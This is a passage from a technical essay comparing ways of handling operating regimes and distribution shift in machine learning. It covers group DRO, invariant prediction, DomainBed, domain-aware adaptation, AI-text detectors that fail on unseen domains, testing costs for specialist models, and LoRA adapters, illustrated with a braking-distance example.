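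The method can also give too much weight to a regime that is merely noisy. If wet-road measurements had a standard deviation of 12 m instead of 6 m, the worst-group prediction would move to 42.5 m. This would make dry-road predictions worse to offset noise that no prediction can remove.

A large network can fit every training example perfectly. The loss is then zero in every group, so minimising the largest loss is no different from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worst group in the test data.

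| Data | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping made ordinary training worse on two of the data sets, so the fairest comparison is between each method's best result. In that comparison, group DRO gained 12 to 47 points. Its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training that also stopped early.

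These groups are defined partly by the correct label, so they are not operating regimes. The smallest bird group, with 56 of 4,795 training images, is waterbirds photographed against land. A specialist for that group would always output "waterbird", and a router would need the correct label to select it. Worst-group training can therefore deal with some failures that splitting a model cannot.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested group DRO on the handwriting of new users, worst-case accuracy was 58.1%, lower than the 62.9% from ordinary training.

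### Relations that hold in every regime

Invariant prediction keeps only the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every regime. In the braking example, speed alone has no such relation to braking distance, but speed and friction together do.

The approach is more useful against signals that stop working. The software update described earlier lowered the best prediction with the wipers on from 44.3 to 35.9 m. If the share of wet roads stays at 20%, the relation between speed and average distance is the same under both versions. An invariant model trained on data from both versions would ignore the wipers and predict 33.5 m throughout. This would discard useful information but protect the predictions against the next update.

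Lin and colleagues proved that mixed data alone generally can't show which relations are invariant, so these methods need environment labels or other side information. Gupta and colleagues also argue that adding information about the environment can reveal a stable relation, as including friction does for braking, so discarding features is not the only way to find one.

Müller and colleagues show how much accuracy an invariant model loses in familiar environments, using a test with coloured digits similar to the one by Lin and colleagues. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80 or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in a new environment. An ordinary model was right 84.6% of the time in the familiar environments and 10.2% in the new one. An invariant model was right 72.8% of the time in the familiar environments and 73.1% in the new one.

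They then used a set of recent images to decide whether the environment was new, and chose the ordinary or the invariant model accordingly. This system scored 84.1% in the familiar environments and 73.1% in the new one. When it made the decision from each image separately, it scored only 14.0% in the new environment. This router only has to detect unfamiliar conditions, not identify the specific regime.

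A model can recognise a new condition and still make inaccurate predictions there. In a test on bicycle rentals, Müller and colleagues trained a model on every season except winter. Their context summary separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, but the squared error was 5.7 in winter, compared with 2.1 in the other seasons.

Invariant prediction and many related methods did poorly in the first broad comparison under common rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training on pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best published methods on all seven data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since examples from the new domain aren't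 available for tuning.

Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method had yet convincingly beaten ordinary training across standard benchmarks, citing DomainBed and two later collections. The conditions set out by Müller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, since extra context can add little on PACS and OfficeHome, which are both in DomainBed. DomainBed compares ways of training one model, so it doesn't test specialists with a router, but its results make a carefully tuned shared model the right baseline for them.

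### Pretrained models under shift

More recent work starts from large pretrained networks. In *DOME*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to describe the style or condition of each image, such as a sketch, a painting or a blurred photograph. This network builds on CLIP, which matches images with captions, and learns from 25 named domains without object labels. In use, a small adapter turns the description into a scale g and a shift b for the features x inside an image classifier, which become x·(1 + g) + b. The system also updates the adapter and a few of the classifier's parameters to make the classifier's predictions more confident and varied.

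DOME reached 66.7% accuracy on damaged photographs, compared with 55.5% without adaptation and 66.4% for the best rival. It tied with the best rival at 68.7% on artistic images and scored 53.9% on sketches, where the best rival scored 50.3%. The same updates without the domain description scored 62.9% on artistic images and 49.9% on sketches, so the description added 4 to 6 points. Adding DOME to four existing adaptation methods raised their accuracy on artistic images by only 0.3 to 1.8 points.

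The results on damaged photographs are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because DOME's training included 15 kinds of artificial damage, apparently the same kinds used in the test. Xu and colleagues state that the images themselves didn't overlap. In a harder test, a classifier trained on photographs had to classify infographics, and DOME had trained on neither. Accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.8%.

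Adaptation also helps less when the base network is stronger. Across 15 artistic styles, DOME improved a standard classifier by 9.1 points, from 59.2% to 68.3%, but improved the largest network tested by only 3.4 points, from 77.9% to 81.3%. On that network, a simple average of CLIP features did almost as well as DOME, at 80.6%.

A context-aware model is not necessarily compact. The system with DOME has 279 million parameters, while the classifier alone has 87 million, so it takes up about as much space as three separate classifiers. It also takes twice as long as TENT to process each image.

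If the context input doesn't cover the new condition, more training data may not help much. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard language network, to distinguish human from machine writing. It matched or beat specialised detectors when the test texts resembled the training texts. They then trained the detector on several benchmarks pooled together and tested it on one they had left out. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

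| Benchmark left out | Detector trained on it | Best pooled detector |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews (IntelLabs) | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Mixed texts (MAGE) | 0.982 | 0.610 |
| Academic texts (FAID) | 0.997 | 0.828 |
| Mixed texts (MIRAGE) | 0.976 | 0.868 |

Pooling removed the loss only for peer reviews. On academic texts, a detector trained on one other benchmark scored 0.920, better than the pooled detector. But the experiment isn't evidence for specialists, because detectors trained on one benchmark usually failed on the others too. The new texts came from a condition that no training set covered, which is a problem for both designs.

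The detector was also confident when it was wrong. Shen and colleagues trained it on nine of MAGE's ten subject domains at a time and tested it on the tenth. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. A system that relied on the detector's confidence to recognise unfamiliar text would miss most of the errors.

### Testing, faults and updates

Separate specialists can take less work to maintain than a single context-aware model, even when both designs make the same predictions. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one stop in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 stops without a failure. Showing this in each of five regimes takes about 15,000 stops for either design. If a developer then changes the wet-road specialist, the tester only has to repeat the 3,000 wet-road stops. A change to the single model can affect every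 regime, so the tester has to repeat all 15,000.

The saving is smaller if the router also changes. A specialist's test result applies only when the router chooses the right specialist. If the router sends 1% of wet stops to the dry-road specialist and each counts as a failure, the system fails ten times as often as the limit allows, even if the wet-road specialist never fails.

Drenkow and colleagues argue that a model optimised for its current context deserves more trust than one optimised for all contexts together, which may matter for safety certification. But optimising a model for a context does not replace testing it there. Their curve contains infinitely many networks, so a tester can check only some of them. In a version with two kinds of image damage, the researchers measured accuracy at 121 combinations.

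How far a fault spreads depends on which parameters the regimes share. Suppose wet-road distances are mistakenly recorded in feet, so that 51.0 m is entered as 167. The wet-road specialist then predicts 167 m, but the dry-road specialist still predicts 29.1 m. A shared model that uses only speed predicts 56.7 m on both roads. A single model of the form k·v² with a separate k for each road confines the fault to wet-road predictions, as the specialists do. In a large network, regimes usually share most of the weights, so the effect on dry-road predictions is hard to predict.

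A speed-only model that continues training on wet stops alone will lose its accuracy on dry roads. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to keep mixing in old data. Specialist models avoid the problem because updating one leaves the others unchanged.

But specialists can't share what they learn. Suppose new tyres shorten all stopping distances by 10%, and the next 100 stops include 80 on dry roads and 20 on wet ones. A single model with a common factor for the tyres can estimate that factor from all 100 stops, while the wet-road specialist has only 20. Splitting the data has the same drawback in initial training, so separate models help only if the difference between regimes is larger than the sampling error in estimating it.

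### Adapters on a shared base

A common compromise is to keep one base network and add a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, for each regime. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the base weights W stay fixed and regime k uses

W_k = W + B_k·A_k

where B_k is a tall, narrow matrix and A_k a short, wide one. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the narrow side is 16, the two matrices contain about 33,000 numbers, compared with about a million in W.

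Sharing a base model and giving each regime its own adapter largely removes the difference between a set of specialists and a single model that takes the regime as an input. Each regime has its own weights, and the regime label selects which adapter to use. Training the base on all the data preserves the benefit of pooling. If the base is then frozen, updating one adapter can't change how the system behaves in other regimes, so testers only have to repeat the tests for that regime. However, a fault in the base still affects every regime.

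Adapters also take much less storage than full copies of a model. Shen and colleagues' adapted detector has about 2.6 million trainable parameters on a base of 355 million. Sixteen such adapters would add about 12% to the size of the base, whereas 16 full copies would need 5.7 billion parameters.

To make adaptation work with few labels, Shen and colleagues first trained the adapter on simulated adaptations. In each round, the adapter took three small gradient steps on ten human and ten machine texts from a known domain. They then changed the adapter's starting point to reduce the error on other texts from that domain. For a new domain, the detector again received ten labelled texts of each kind.

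At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the unadapted detector caught 58.8% of machine texts in the held-out MAGE domains, and the adapted one caught 62.5%. A weighted combination of the two caught 69.0%. For comparison, a detector trained on all ten domains caught 80.1% on MAGE's standard test. On a separate collection of ChatGPT answers, adaptation lowered the average from 89.6% to 86.0%, while the combination raised it to 92.1%.

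Results on that collection were about the same with 5, 10, 20 or 50 labelled texts of each kind. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the starting point, which all domains share. If so, the experiment supports better shared training more than it supports a separate adapter for each domain.

A system with adapters still has to recognise the regime, and a wrong adapter can do as much harm as a wrong specialist. An adapter can change how a network uses its existing knowledge, but it is probably too small to store a second phone book. Regimes that each require a large body of separate knowledge still need a bigger model or full specialists.
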